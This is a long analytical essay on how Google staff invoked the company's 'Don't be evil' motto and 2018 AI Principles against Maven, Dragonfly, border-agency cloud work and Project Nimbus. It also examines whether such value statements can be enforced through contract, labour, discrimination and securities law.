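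Academics lent their support in May, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who campaign for limits on military robots, published its *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. The signatories backed the demand to end the contract and asked Google and Alphabet to commit not to develop military technologies. Casilli (2018), writing as one of the first signatories in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, presents the AI Principles as a result of the "joint action" of academics and staff. The timing only partly supports this. Greene had announced in April that Google was drafting principles, so neither the academics' letter nor the resignations in May can explain that decision. Either might have affected what the principles contained or helped persuade management not to renew the contract.

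The protest would have gone differently at a company where staff could not easily find out about a contract or discuss it with each other. Google had encouraged employees to speak out since its early days, and they had circulated petitions on other subjects before. In its code of conduct, Google still describes sharing information "pretty freely" inside the company and gives TGIF, its regular all-staff meeting, as the example. Staff discussed Maven on internal mailing lists, questioned executives about it at a company meeting and gathered thousands of signatures on the company's own systems. The motto was part of this culture, and the code's closing line, where it appeared, told people to speak up, but staff could have organized the protest through open meetings and mailing lists without it.

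Google's staff could have written nearly the same letter if the company had never had a motto. They would still have had the moral objection, the stated value about users' trust and the warning about talent. Management would probably still have given way, because the contract was so small and researchers were so scarce.

The motto may have had a larger effect years earlier, though, by shaping who came to work at Google. Page and Brin had told investors that talented people joined because Google empowered them to change the world. People who took that promise seriously were presumably more likely to sign a letter against drone work, and more likely to leave. If so, the motto contributed to the staff pressure that looks like a rival explanation. Testing this would require knowing why people joined Google and why they signed, which can't be learned from the signature counts. The motto was still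 in the code in April 2026, when, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), organisers of a new letter reported hundreds of signatures from AI researchers. But Google's workforce and the politics of military AI had also changed by then, so comparing 2018 with later years doesn't settle the question either.

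## Google's 2018 AI Principles in use, from Dragonfly to Project Nimbus

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018. On 1 August, The Intercept, an American investigative news site, revealed that Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Unlike the staff who had opposed Maven, who quoted a motto and a line about users' trust, staff who opposed Dragonfly could quote the principles' list of things Google had said it would not do. But they had to show that the list covered a search engine.

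### What Google promised

Google first listed seven objectives, writing that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available for uses that fit these aims. The four Exclusions followed, each containing words that need interpretation.

| What Google said it would not pursue | Words that need judgement | A question they leave open |
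|---|---|---|
| "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm" | "overall"; benefits that "substantially outweigh the risks" | Who does the weighing? |
| Weapons, and other technologies for injuring people | "principal purpose or implementation"; "directly facilitate" | Does software that helps an army find a target directly facilitate injury? |
| "Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | "internationally accepted norms" | What is the norm if many governments do the same? |
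| "Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | "purpose"; "widely accepted principles" | Does the purpose of the tool count, or what the customer does with it? |

All four prohibitions apply only to AI. Directly below them, Google wrote that it would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. So an employee could not prove a breach just by showing that the customer was an army.

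Management could find support in the objectives too. Google promised in the first to make accurate information available but also to respect the "cultural, social, and legal norms" of each country it works in, and China's legal norms include censorship. Google said in the seventh that it would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom, a distinction that became important when the disputes moved to cloud contracts.

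In *Google: New Guiding Principles on AI show progress*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected that Google had often used generic terms instead of legal ones, which left room for different interpretations. "Unfair bias", for example, can mean things that human rights law doesn't address. In December 2018 Google called the principles "intentionally high-level to allow flexibility as technology and circumstances evolve". That flexibility makes it matter more who interprets the principles.

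### Who applied the principles

Google's Responsible Innovation team was the first to review projects. Jen Gennai founded the team in 2018 after helping to write the principles, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. It started with about half a dozen full-time staff and drew on ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on technical matters, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. In the first six months, these groups carried out more than 100 reviews and found that most projects fitted the principles.

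Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* sets out the steps on one page. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked through new research papers and product ideas. The reviewers identified the relevant principles, weighed the likely benefits and harms, and consulted earlier decisions, which Google compared to case law. Then they decided whether Google should pursue the application and recommended changes. The executive council decided cases that might affect several products.

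Reviewers did turn work down. In 2018 the council backed a proposal from Google's cloud business not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. In 2019 a cloud committee rejected a product for judging people's creditworthiness because it might disadvantage people by race or gender, and it reached the same decision after a second review in 2020. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), a separate committee of four senior executives, whose decisions had to be unanimous, reviewed early-stage deals with cloud customers for custom AI work that went beyond Google's generally available products. On that description, the committee would not have reviewed a government that bought only standard tools.

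The process gave project teams and executives a good deal of say but gave dissenters very little formal standing. Google's one-page summary describes no way for an employee outside a project to open a review, argue a side or read the decision. The comparison with case law fails here, since courts usually hear both parties and publish their reasons. Management had some grounds for secrecy, because reviews dealt with unreleased products and customers' plans, and Google's internal discussions were leaking to the press almost as they happened.

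In 2019 Google set up an eight-member external council to consider questions such as whether AI should improve military drones. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reported that Google shut it down about a week later, after a resignation and pressure from employees over one member's social views. Employees therefore helped end a body that might have given a second opinion, though only an advisory one, on the Exclusions.

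### How Google kept Dragonfly from its own reviewers

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew, citing censorship and the hacking of activists' Gmail accounts. Executives began discussing a return in 2016, and engineers started on a prototype app in early 2017, more than a year before Google had AI principles. The app would block thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "student protest", and would link users' searches to their phone numbers, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it. Managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues outside the project.

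Google's privacy, security and legal teams normally review every new product. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company, took on Dragonfly's privacy review in January 2017. He and his colleagues concluded in a report of more than a dozen pages that Google would have to operate as part of the Chinese state's policing and surveillance system, and that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for the company to resist government requests by legal means. Zunger told The Intercept that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality, and three other sources supported this account. Beaumont did not answer The Intercept's questions. Zunger had planned to present the report to Sundar Pichai and other leaders, but they held the meeting in June 2017 without telling him.

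Later reviewers could see only part of the system. They approved some of the code after colleagues told them it involved no user data. After the news broke, they looked again and felt that those colleagues had deliberately misled them, according to The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act Over Company's "Unethical and Unaccountable" China Censorship Plan* (2018). Any review under the AI Principles would have the same weakness, because a reviewer can't apply an exclusion to a feature that nobody has disclosed.

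### The August letter

By mid-August about 1,400 employees had signed a letter to management, and the count later passed 1,700, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company's secretive China search project*. The signatories complained that Google had kept Dragonfly secret and pressed on with it "even with the AI Principles in place". They wrote that this made clear that "the principles alone are not enough". They did not argue in the letter that Dragonfly broke the Exclusions, and said they were discussing the ethics elsewhere.

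BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company's Secret, Censored Search Engine* reproduced the letter, which made four demands. The signatories wanted an ethics review structure that included rank-and-file representatives. They also wanted ombudspeople chosen with real input from staff, and enough openness for each employee to make an ethical choice about what to work on. Finally, they asked Google to publish assessments of three projects against the AI Principles: Dragonfly, Maven and "Airgap GCP", a version of Google's cloud cut off from outside networks. They framed the demands as a "Code Yellow", Google's standard engineering procedure for urgent problems, which assigns an executive and requires updates at least weekly.

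These were mostly requests for a formal role in the company's procedures. Two employees who circulated the letter claimed in their covering email that Dragonfly "violates our AI principles", but added that the letter was "not about Dragonfly specifically". They argued that staff could not keep organising against one project after another, especially when they might not know that a project existed. They identified a real problem, since hardly anyone at Google could see the work covered by the principles, even though everyone could read them.

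Pichai and Sergey Brin answered questions at a staff meeting on 16 August. Brin said that Google was not compromising its principles, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Pichai called the plans exploratory and said the company was "not close to launching a search product in China". He also appealed to Google's stated values, arguing that because its mission was to organise the world's information and China had a fifth of the world's people, Google had to think seriously about doing more there. This is a respectable argument, and people outside Google had made versions of it, reasoning that a limited search engine serves Chinese users better than none.

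His description of the plans was harder to defend. The Intercept's *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018) reported that Google's search chief, Ben Gomes, had told the Dragonfly team in July to have the product ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed".

### Did the Exclusions cover Dragonfly?

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist who worked on search accuracy, resigned in August and told The Intercept (2018) that Dragonfly violated the AI Principles' exclusion on human rights. "What are Google's ethical red lines?" he asked. "We already wrote some down, but now we seem to be crossing those." His resignation letter also relied on the exclusion on surveillance, according to AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. Poulson believed he was one of about five people who resigned over the project.

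To show that Dragonfly violated the text of the AI Principles, Poulson had to establish that a search engine counted as AI and that Dragonfly's purpose was at odds with human rights. The Intercept argued that Google's search system counted because it uses AI, and asked Google about this but got no answer. Poulson skipped this step in a later article for The Intercept (2018), where he quoted the promise with an ellipsis in place of the words that limit it to AI. On human rights, Google could have replied that Dragonfly's purpose was to give people information and that censorship was a condition set by Chinese law. Poulson had strong evidence against that reply, since engineers had put "human rights" on a blacklist and written code to show air-quality data only from a source in Beijing.

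Management mostly avoided discussing the clause. Poulson recalled that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told him that only a small share of queries would be censored and that China's surveillance was comparable to secret American warrants for catching foreign spies. If that comparison held, it would weaken any claim about "internationally accepted norms". In October Pichai said that Google could "serve well over 99 percent" of queries (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Employees urge Google to drop Chinese 'Dragonfly' project over human rights concerns*, 2018). Poulson thought this missed the point, because political speech could be a tiny fraction of searches and still be the censorship's target. John Hennessy, who chaired Alphabet, was more candid, saying that anybody who does business in China "compromises some of their core values".

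Fourteen human rights organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, also quoted Google's words in an open letter to Pichai in late August (Human Rights Watch, 2018). They cited the human rights exclusion, Google's code of conduct and its commitments as a member of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that sets standards on privacy and free expression. The initiative's standards arguably fit the case better than the AI Principles, because they deal directly with government censorship and aren't limited to AI. Google replied on 26 October that it had not committed to building the product. WITNESS, one of the fourteen, complained that the company still hadn't explained how such a product could comply with Google's promises.

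Commentators cited Google's older motto. Meyer (2018), in *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine*, defended the protesters by quoting the line in the code of conduct that tells staff not to be evil and to speak up. The August signatories had not quoted that line.

On 27 November staff published a second letter, this time signing it openly. It began with ten names, six of them in senior or leadership roles, and had 407 by noon the next day, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product*. That was about 0.5% of the workforce, compared with 1.6% in the original August count, but signing openly carried a much larger personal risk. They demanded that Google cancel Dragonfly and didn't mention the AI Principles. They wrote that many of them had joined Google with its values in mind, "including its previous position on Chinese censorship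 and surveillance". That position supported their case better than the Exclusions did, because Google had stopped running a censored search engine in China and said why, so nobody needed to debate whether the promise covered Dragonfly. Google repeated that its work was exploratory.

### What ended the project

Dragonfly stalled after a dispute over search records. Its engineers had been using queries that people typed into 265.com, a Chinese web directory owned by Google. They checked which of the resulting sites China's firewall blocked and built a list of thousands to remove. Google's rules required its privacy staff to review such use of people's searches, but these staff learned of it only from The Intercept's reporting. They confronted the executives in charge, who then told engineers to stop using the data. The team had to switch to Chinese-language searches from countries such as the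 United States and Malaysia, which were a poor substitute, and Google moved several groups of engineers to other work. Two people familiar with the plans told The Intercept that this had effectively ended Dragonfly (*Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation*, 17 December 2018).

On this account, the privacy team did the most direct damage to Dragonfly. It had a formal role in the process and could point to a specific rule that colleagues had broken. But a privacy review had existed since 2017 and had stopped nothing until after a leak. Executives who still badly wanted Dragonfly could presumably have sought approval for the data or found another source. They let the work lapse instead, which suggests that the project had become too politically damaging to continue. Two of The Intercept's sources said that the leaks and the backlash had forced executives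 to shelve it, at least for a time.

Much of the pressure on Google to drop Dragonfly came from Congress and the White House. Senators from both parties called the plan "deeply troubling", and Vice President Mike Pence demanded that Google end it. Members of Congress questioned Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, and then Pichai about it. In December 2018 Pichai would say only that there were no plans to launch "right now". In March 2019 staff reported about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code since December, which Google called "wholly inaccurate speculation", according to TechSpot (2019). On 16 July 2019 Google's vice president for public policy, Karan Bhatia, told Senator Josh Hawley, "we have terminated that", according to the transcript in Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). Hawley got a plain statement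 on the record, but BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has "Terminated"* reported that Google said work had stopped months earlier and would not rule out a censored search app in the future.

The human rights groups gave politicians and staff a detailed case to cite, and Amnesty organised a day of protest alongside the November letter. But The Next Web reported that Amnesty's secretary general, Kumi Naidoo, was worried that Google seemed to have shelved Dragonfly over "internal process" rather than human rights. Another possible explanation is unrelated to pressure from campaigners, politicians or staff. Google needed Beijing's approval to launch, and managers had told the Dragonfly team that the main obstacle was the trade war between the United States and China.

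The AI Principles probably contributed the least to ending Dragonfly. They gave Poulson a reason to resign that journalists and senators could easily understand, and his resignation helped keep the story in the news. But when Google confirmed that the project had ended, it did not say whether Dragonfly had been compatible with the Exclusions, so later dissenters gained no precedent even though the project had been stopped.

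### Cloud contracts and the border agencies

Google sometimes cited the principles itself. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit the AI Principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Either reason might have been enough. Data Center Dynamics presented the withdrawal as a concession to protesters.

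In August 2019, while US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was looking for a cloud provider, a group called Googlers for Human Rights petitioned Google to promise not to support CBP, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or the refugee resettlement office "until they stop engaging in human rights abuses". The group cited the separation of migrant children from their parents and poor conditions in detention. The petition opened on a Wednesday, and more than 900 employees had signed it by Friday afternoon, according to MarketBeat (2019). That was a little under 1% of the workforce.

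The petitioners relied on the human rights exclusion. Casey reports in *As Immigration Battle Heats Up, Googlers Take Preemptive Action* that they reminded Google how often it had advertised its ethical commitments. In a passage quoted by The Progressive, they also argued that "by any interpretation" CBP and ICE were in grave violation of international human rights. But they were asking Google to judge its customer, and even someone who accepted their argument could doubt whether the clause applied. Google had promised not to build AI *technologies* whose purpose contravened human rights, and this contract was for general cloud computing, which an agency might use for payroll as easily as for detention.

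Google didn't offer that reading, or any other. A spokesperson declined to tell Business Insider whether the company had bid, and Google did not respond to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *Google Employees Call For Pledge Not to Work With ICE* (2019). Google did not make the public pledge that week. It was also under pressure from the right. President Trump had said days earlier that he was watching the company closely, and Republicans were accusing it of bias against conservatives, though congressional hearings had produced no evidence of this. A promise to boycott the government's immigration agencies would have strengthened that accusation.

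### Project Nimbus and the DeepMind letter

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a roughly $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. That October more than 90 Google employees and more than 300 at Amazon backed an anonymous letter in the Guardian calling on both companies to withdraw. They appealed to the broad value that technology should serve people everywhere, rather than to one of the Exclusions. During the war in Gaza, staff repeated the demand in *Workers Call on Google Leadership to Drop Nimbus and Publicly Condemn Genocide*. They wrote that Google had ignored hundreds of employees who objected internally and had retaliated against organisers. They believed that ending its relationship with the Israeli military was by far the most important thing Google could do to disrupt the bloodshed.

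Google said that the Nimbus contract was for Israeli government ministries using its commercial cloud, that those ministries had agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work was "not directed at" secret or military uses connected with weapons or spying. This answer relied on the distinction between general-purpose tools and custom work in Google's 2018 principles. It also shifted the question from what Google would build to what customers had agreed to in a contract, which employees could neither read in full nor enforce. Critics doubted Google's description. In April 2024 Time magazine reported on a draft contract under which Google would bill Israel's defence ministry for consulting, and the ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud. The draft shows why staff wanted to see more than a summary, though it does not prove that anyone used the cloud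 for weapons.

On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the cloud chief, Thomas Kurian. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more soon afterwards, and the organisers put the total at about 50. Google said it dismissed them for disrupting work and occupying offices, not for their opinions, but some of those dismissed said they had taken no part in the disruption. Pichai told staff that the company was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. An employer can reasonably refuse to let protesters occupy an executive's office. But the protesters had turned to sit-ins after years of letters, and Google kept the Nimbus contract while the dismissals made it riskier for anyone to raise it again.

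A month later, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter dated 16 May. They made up roughly 5% of the laboratory's staff. According to Time, which reported on the letter that August, they wrote that any involvement with the military or weapons manufacturing went against the laboratory's mission and Google's stated AI Principles. They said they were not taking a position on any particular conflict. They asked management to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off any military users from DeepMind's technology, and to set up a new governance body to prevent such use in future.

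The signatories claimed more than the principles contained. In 2018 Google had expressly reserved the right to work with the military, so it could deny a breach without disputing the facts about its customers. DeepMind employees had a separate reason to expect stricter limits, because the laboratory's founders had secured a promise against military use when they sold it to Google in 2014. That promise was not part of the AI Principles. Google told Time that it complied with the principles and repeated its description of Nimbus. At a staff meeting in June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms. Four employees told Time that they had received no meaningful response.

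### Who decides what the words cover

Before June 2018, Google employees who opposed military work had to persuade management that it was wrong. Once Google had published specific commitments, they could instead try to show that it had already ruled the work out. This approach puts dissenters at a disadvantage when management answers that a commitment doesn't apply. If Nimbus is outside the Exclusions, Google has kept its promise and can treat the matter as closed without addressing whether the contract is right. Dissenters can return to the moral argument, but they have already put their effort into debating the meaning of a clause.

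Management usually wins such arguments because it knows what the project is and decides what the clause means. It can also decline to interpret the clause, as it did over Dragonfly and the border contract. An employee who reads the clause differently may have nobody to appeal to, even if that reading is right.

Some of this is unavoidable, because somebody has to apply words like "widely accepted", and a petition supported by 1% of the staff is a poor way to do it. The border petitioners thought that "any interpretation" favoured them, but the elected government that ran those agencies plainly disagreed. If a few hundred signatures could settle what the Exclusions meant, employees with other politics could also block work that the first group approved of. Management at least has to deal with the results across the whole company, and its reviewers sometimes refused profitable work.

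That is an argument against letting protesters decide, but it leaves room for someone other than management to do so. Poulson complained that Google gave no weight to a consensus among fourteen human rights organisations, which are better informed about what is "widely accepted" than an executive or an engineer. The August 2018 signatories had asked only for some ordinary employees among the reviewers and for published assessments. DeepMind's staff were still asking for a new governance body in 2024. In February 2025 Google removed the Exclusions, and Human Rights Watch (2025) observed that its red lines no longer applied.

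## Whether a value statement can be enforced in law

In November 2021 three fired Google engineers sued the company for breach of contract, arguing that "Don't be evil" was a term of the contract. They settled before any court ruled on the argument. Other dissenters have relied on laws about labour relations, discrimination, investor protection and whistleblowing. Under those laws a value statement can help to show what a company told people or what an employee believed, but it is not enough on its own to prove a claim.

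| Route | Who can bring a claim | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (California) | An employee who is party to the contract | The company made a binding promise to the employee and broke it |
| Labour law (US) | Anyone can file a charge, but only the labour board's general counsel can prosecute | The company punished employees for acting together to improve their lot as employees |
| Securities law (US) | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or investors who bought or sold shares | The company misled investors about something that mattered to them |
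| Whistleblower law (California) | An employee | The company retaliated because the employee reported what he or she reasonably believed was a breach of the law |
| Employment law (UK) | An employee | The employer penalised a protected belief or a qualifying disclosure |

Charity law also matters at OpenAI, where former staff filed a brief about the Charter in someone else's lawsuit.

### Contract

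California law presumes that employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time for almost any reason. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that judges may infer an agreement to limit dismissals from the whole relationship, including the employer's personnel policies, its assurances about job security and the employee's length of service. But an employee who has signed a document stating that the job is at will can rarely prove an implied agreement that it isn't.

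An employer may be able to end even a binding policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court let a telephone company end a job-security policy that had no fixed term. The employer had to wait a reasonable time, give reasonable notice and leave alone any benefits staff had already earned. Google could presumably withdraw a promise in its code of conduct on similar terms.

Both cases were about keeping a job, a normal subject for an employment contract. A promise about how the company treats the rest of the world is further from what such contracts usually cover. California courts also refuse to enforce promises too vague to show what each side had to do, and a general value such as "Don't be evil" is clearly open to that objection.

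The lawsuit by Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke avoided part of the problem. WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto* reports that they had signed conduct rules containing the motto when they joined Google. In 2019 they helped circulate the petition against work for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). That November Google fired them and a fourth engineer, Laurence Berland, for "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies.

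Their main argument concerned their own duties more than Google's choice of customer. The code told staff not to be evil and to speak up, and Google could dismiss anyone who broke it. They argued that the contract therefore required them to protest, and that Google broke it by firing them for doing so. The argument is clever because it relies on the code binding employees more tightly than it binds the company. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, argued that the motto must mean something if Google could fire people for ignoring it. She said juries interpret many kinds of contract terms, and that this one was "not so 'out there' as to be unenforceable".

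She had a point, since courts regularly apply loose standards such as "reasonable" and "good faith". But judges have many earlier decisions on what those terms mean and none on what counts as evil at a search company. Even if a court had accepted that employees had a duty to speak up, it might not have found that the company had promised not to fire them for doing so.

The engineers' hiring dates might also have mattered. ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don't be evil' code* reports that Google hired Duke in August 2011, Waldman in January 2018 and Rivers in February 2019. So Duke and Waldman joined when the code still explained the motto as "doing the right thing more generally", while Rivers joined after the 2018 edit, when only the code's closing line still contained the motto.

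The engineers made four other claims, most of which would also have met difficulties. They said Google had breached the duty of good faith that California law implies in every contract, but under *Guz* that duty cannot add obligations the contract doesn't contain. They said they had relied on the motto to their detriment, but that claim requires a clear promise. They said the firings violated public policy, but the California courts look for such a policy in constitutions, statutes and regulations, not in company documents. They also accused Google of slandering one of them by suggesting that she had shared confidential documents with the media, a claim that didn't depend on the motto.

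Google's stated reason for the firings could have defeated most of the case, so a jury would have had to decide whether to believe it before interpreting the motto "Don't be evil." According to Bloomberg's *Biden Labor Board Counsel Revives Google Illegal Firing Claims*, a Google spokesperson said the engineers had searched systematically for other employees' materials and distributed confidential business and client information. The engineers replied that every Google employee could see the information about the company's software trial with CBP, and that they had warned colleagues to keep it internal.

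The court never ruled on the argument from the code of conduct. In March 2022 Google settled the lawsuit together with a labour case over the same firings, on terms that neither side disclosed. Later dissenters cannot infer from the settlement whether the argument was sound, because Google had other reasons to want both cases to end.

### Labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects American employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors and managers. An employee punished for such activity can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) but can't sue under the Act. The board's general counsel, whom the president appoints, decides whether to prosecute. If the case succeeds, the employee can get back their job and lost pay.

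The National Labor Relations Act readily covers employees' protests about pay or safety. Employees protesting about a customer have to show a link to their own interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read those interests broadly enough to include some political causes, but said that at some point the link becomes too weak for the Act to apply. This limit reflects the view that the law exists to let workers bargain over their work, while management decides what to sell and to whom. Engineers can object that what they are told to build is part of their working conditions. Someone who writes software for drones may care more about how it is used than about the office temperature, a common subject of protected complaints.

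The NLRB general counsel's office took both sides of this question over the Google firings. The Communications Workers of America, a union, filed the case on 3 December 2019 (NLRB, *Google, LLC and Alphabet Inc., a single employer*). A year later the office, under the Trump appointee Peter Robb, accused Google of illegally firing Berland and another engineer, Kathryn Spiers. Spiers had written a pop-up message reminding colleagues of their right to organise, and Google said she had abused her access to internal tools. Berland said the complaint confirmed workers' right to speak about "issues of ethical business" (Connecticut Public, 2020).

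That was optimistic, because the same office had dismissed the charges from Rivers, Waldman and Duke. Burgess said its lawyers had concluded that the Act did not cover protest against Google's work with CBP.

After Joe Biden became president, Robb's acting successor, Peter Sung Ohr, took a wider view of mutual aid. In March 2021 he told regional offices that employees' advocacy could qualify even when they had "not explicitly connected their activity to workplace concerns", as Law360's *NLRB Memo Signals Expansion Of Workers' Protected Activity* quotes him. In May, on the same facts, he revived the three dismissed charges, writing that Google had "arguably violated" the law.

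An administrative judge in San Francisco began hearing the case that summer. Berland had already settled separately, and the NLRB approved his agreement in July, according to Fortune's *Google settles employee fired over activism* (2021). The judge later ordered Google to produce more than 1,500 documents that it had tried to withhold as privileged. Google asked for permission to appeal in February 2022 and settled the following month. CNN's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* (2022) reports that the agreement covered four people Google had fired and two who said it had coercively questioned and unlawfully disciplined them.

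Google said it was pleased to avoid years of proceedings and had always supported employees' right to speak about "working conditions", which is the kind of speech the Act most clearly protects. Spiers said that Google could fire whoever it wanted if it was willing to fight in court, and that "there is no real recourse" (Masmoudi, 2022, *Today's News & Commentary*). The order to produce documents suggests that she was slightly too pessimistic, because even a weak legal claim can burden a company that has to open its files to defend itself.

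By 2026 the general counsel's office had returned to a narrow reading, which it applied in a case about Microsoft. In 2024 two Microsoft employees organised a protest at the company's headquarters against its business with the Israeli government. Security staff told them repeatedly to move the event to public property nearby, and Microsoft fired them after they went ahead. In the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), dated 10 July, the board's lawyers advised that the firings were lawful because the protesters wanted to end a business relationship, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza and collect money for relief.

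The protesters made two arguments that other dissenters might use. The first was that ties with Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its finances and eventually their pay. The lawyers thought this connection too indirect, and cited earlier decisions that efforts to influence a company's product or direction are unprotected even if they affect its finances. Google staff had made a similar argument in 2018, when they warned that Maven would harm the brand and recruitment. The protesters also cited Microsoft's requirement that employees take part in diversity and inclusion initiatives, which the lawyers considered irrelevant because the protesters weren't trying to change it. By the same logic, a code's instruction that staff speak up would not turn a protest about a customer into one about working conditions.

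Adding a workplace demand may not be enough. The invitation to the Microsoft protest linked to a toolkit, which linked to a months-old petition that included a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees. The lawyers considered this too indirect. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026) concludes that a real workplace demand has to be an objective of the protest itself.

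Decker (2026) points out in *September 4, 2026* that the advice doesn't bind the board or the courts. The board's decision in *Home Depot* (2024) is more generous to employees. It protected an employee who refused to remove a "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) message from a work apron, because the message grew out of complaints about racism at that store. It also held that an activity can be protected when improving working conditions is only one of its objectives. But in 2025 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the decision on other grounds, and the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the board to overturn it.

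Some of the employees whom Google fired over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, have made more progress with discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to retaliate against staff for opposing discrimination at work. The Nimbus protesters had objected to the contract and also accused Google of mistreating Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees. HR Dive reports that in September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman let their Title VII claims proceed. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, and at that stage she rejected Google's argument that it had a legitimate interest in a "harmonious and efficient operation".

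A related case shows that the AI Principles themselves may contribute little to a legal claim. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reproduces part of a July ruling by Judge Jesse Furman in *Skaf v. Google*, which allowed some of the claims to go forward. Skaf had worked at Google since 2009. In 2021 she asked whether Nimbus complied with the Exclusions on injury and human rights, and by her account Google "informally flagged" her but issued no official reprimand. In March 2024 she complained to Google's employee relations department about ethnic harassment, and she alleges that managers immediately dropped talks about a transfer that could have led to promotion. Discrimination law covers retaliation for complaining about harassment, but an employee who suffers for quoting the AI Principles has to find some other law that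 the company broke.

### Securities law

A company commits securities fraud if it knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors who sue must also show that they bought or sold shares and that the deception caused them a loss, but the SEC doesn't have to prove that any investor lost money. If the penalties in a successful SEC case exceed $1 million, an employee whose report led to the case may receive 10–30% of them.

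Courts dismiss many statements about corporate values as "puffery", meaning they are too vague for an investor to rely on. A reasonable person does not buy shares because a company claims to have integrity, since nearly every company does. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this reasoning to Hewlett-Packard in 2017. Shareholders had sued after the chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of the company's conduct standards. The court called such codes "inherently aspirational" and found that Hewlett-Packard had not promised that everyone would obey its code. Listed companies must disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior officers, so the opposite ruling could have made almost any executive's misconduct a fraud on investors.

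A statement is harder to dismiss as puffery when it describes facts that someone could check. In 2014 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, revived a suit against JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. The company had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and round-the-clock environmental teams. The investors alleged that it already knew the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. These details could have reassured investors about a problem the company was allegedly hiding, even though it hadn't guaranteed that it would never pollute.

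In August 2025 a former Google employee applied this kind of argument to the AI Principles in a confidential complaint to the SEC. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the complaint and its attached internal documents. In July 2024 someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud support staff to make Gemini, Google's AI model, more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The sender's name matched that of an employee at CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complainant describes as a military contractor. Support staff made suggestions and ran tests, and the customer eventually reported that the problem had resolved itself.

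The complainant argues that this work broke Google's promises on weapons and surveillance, which were still in force in 2024. The complainant also says Google misled investors and regulators, because it had repeated its policies in federal filings. Google denies breaking the AI Principles. It says its staff answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, which "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible".

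A small bill doesn't prove that the use was trivial. The Washington Post notes that Google's video intelligence service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 would buy about 1,333 more minutes, for a total of roughly 39 hours of footage. The request concerned Gemini, which may cost a different amount.

The small bill is a much better defence in securities law. An investor deciding whether to buy Alphabet shares would hardly care about a $200 account, but might care about a scandal if the account was one of many. The complainant would also have to show that the people responsible for Google's filings knew the statements were misleading, and a support worker's reply to one ticket is poor evidence of that. The wording of the Exclusions also helps Google, because it promised not to pursue technologies whose "principal purpose or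 implementation" was to injure people, and Gemini is a general-purpose model. The complainant says the footage related to operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence for it.

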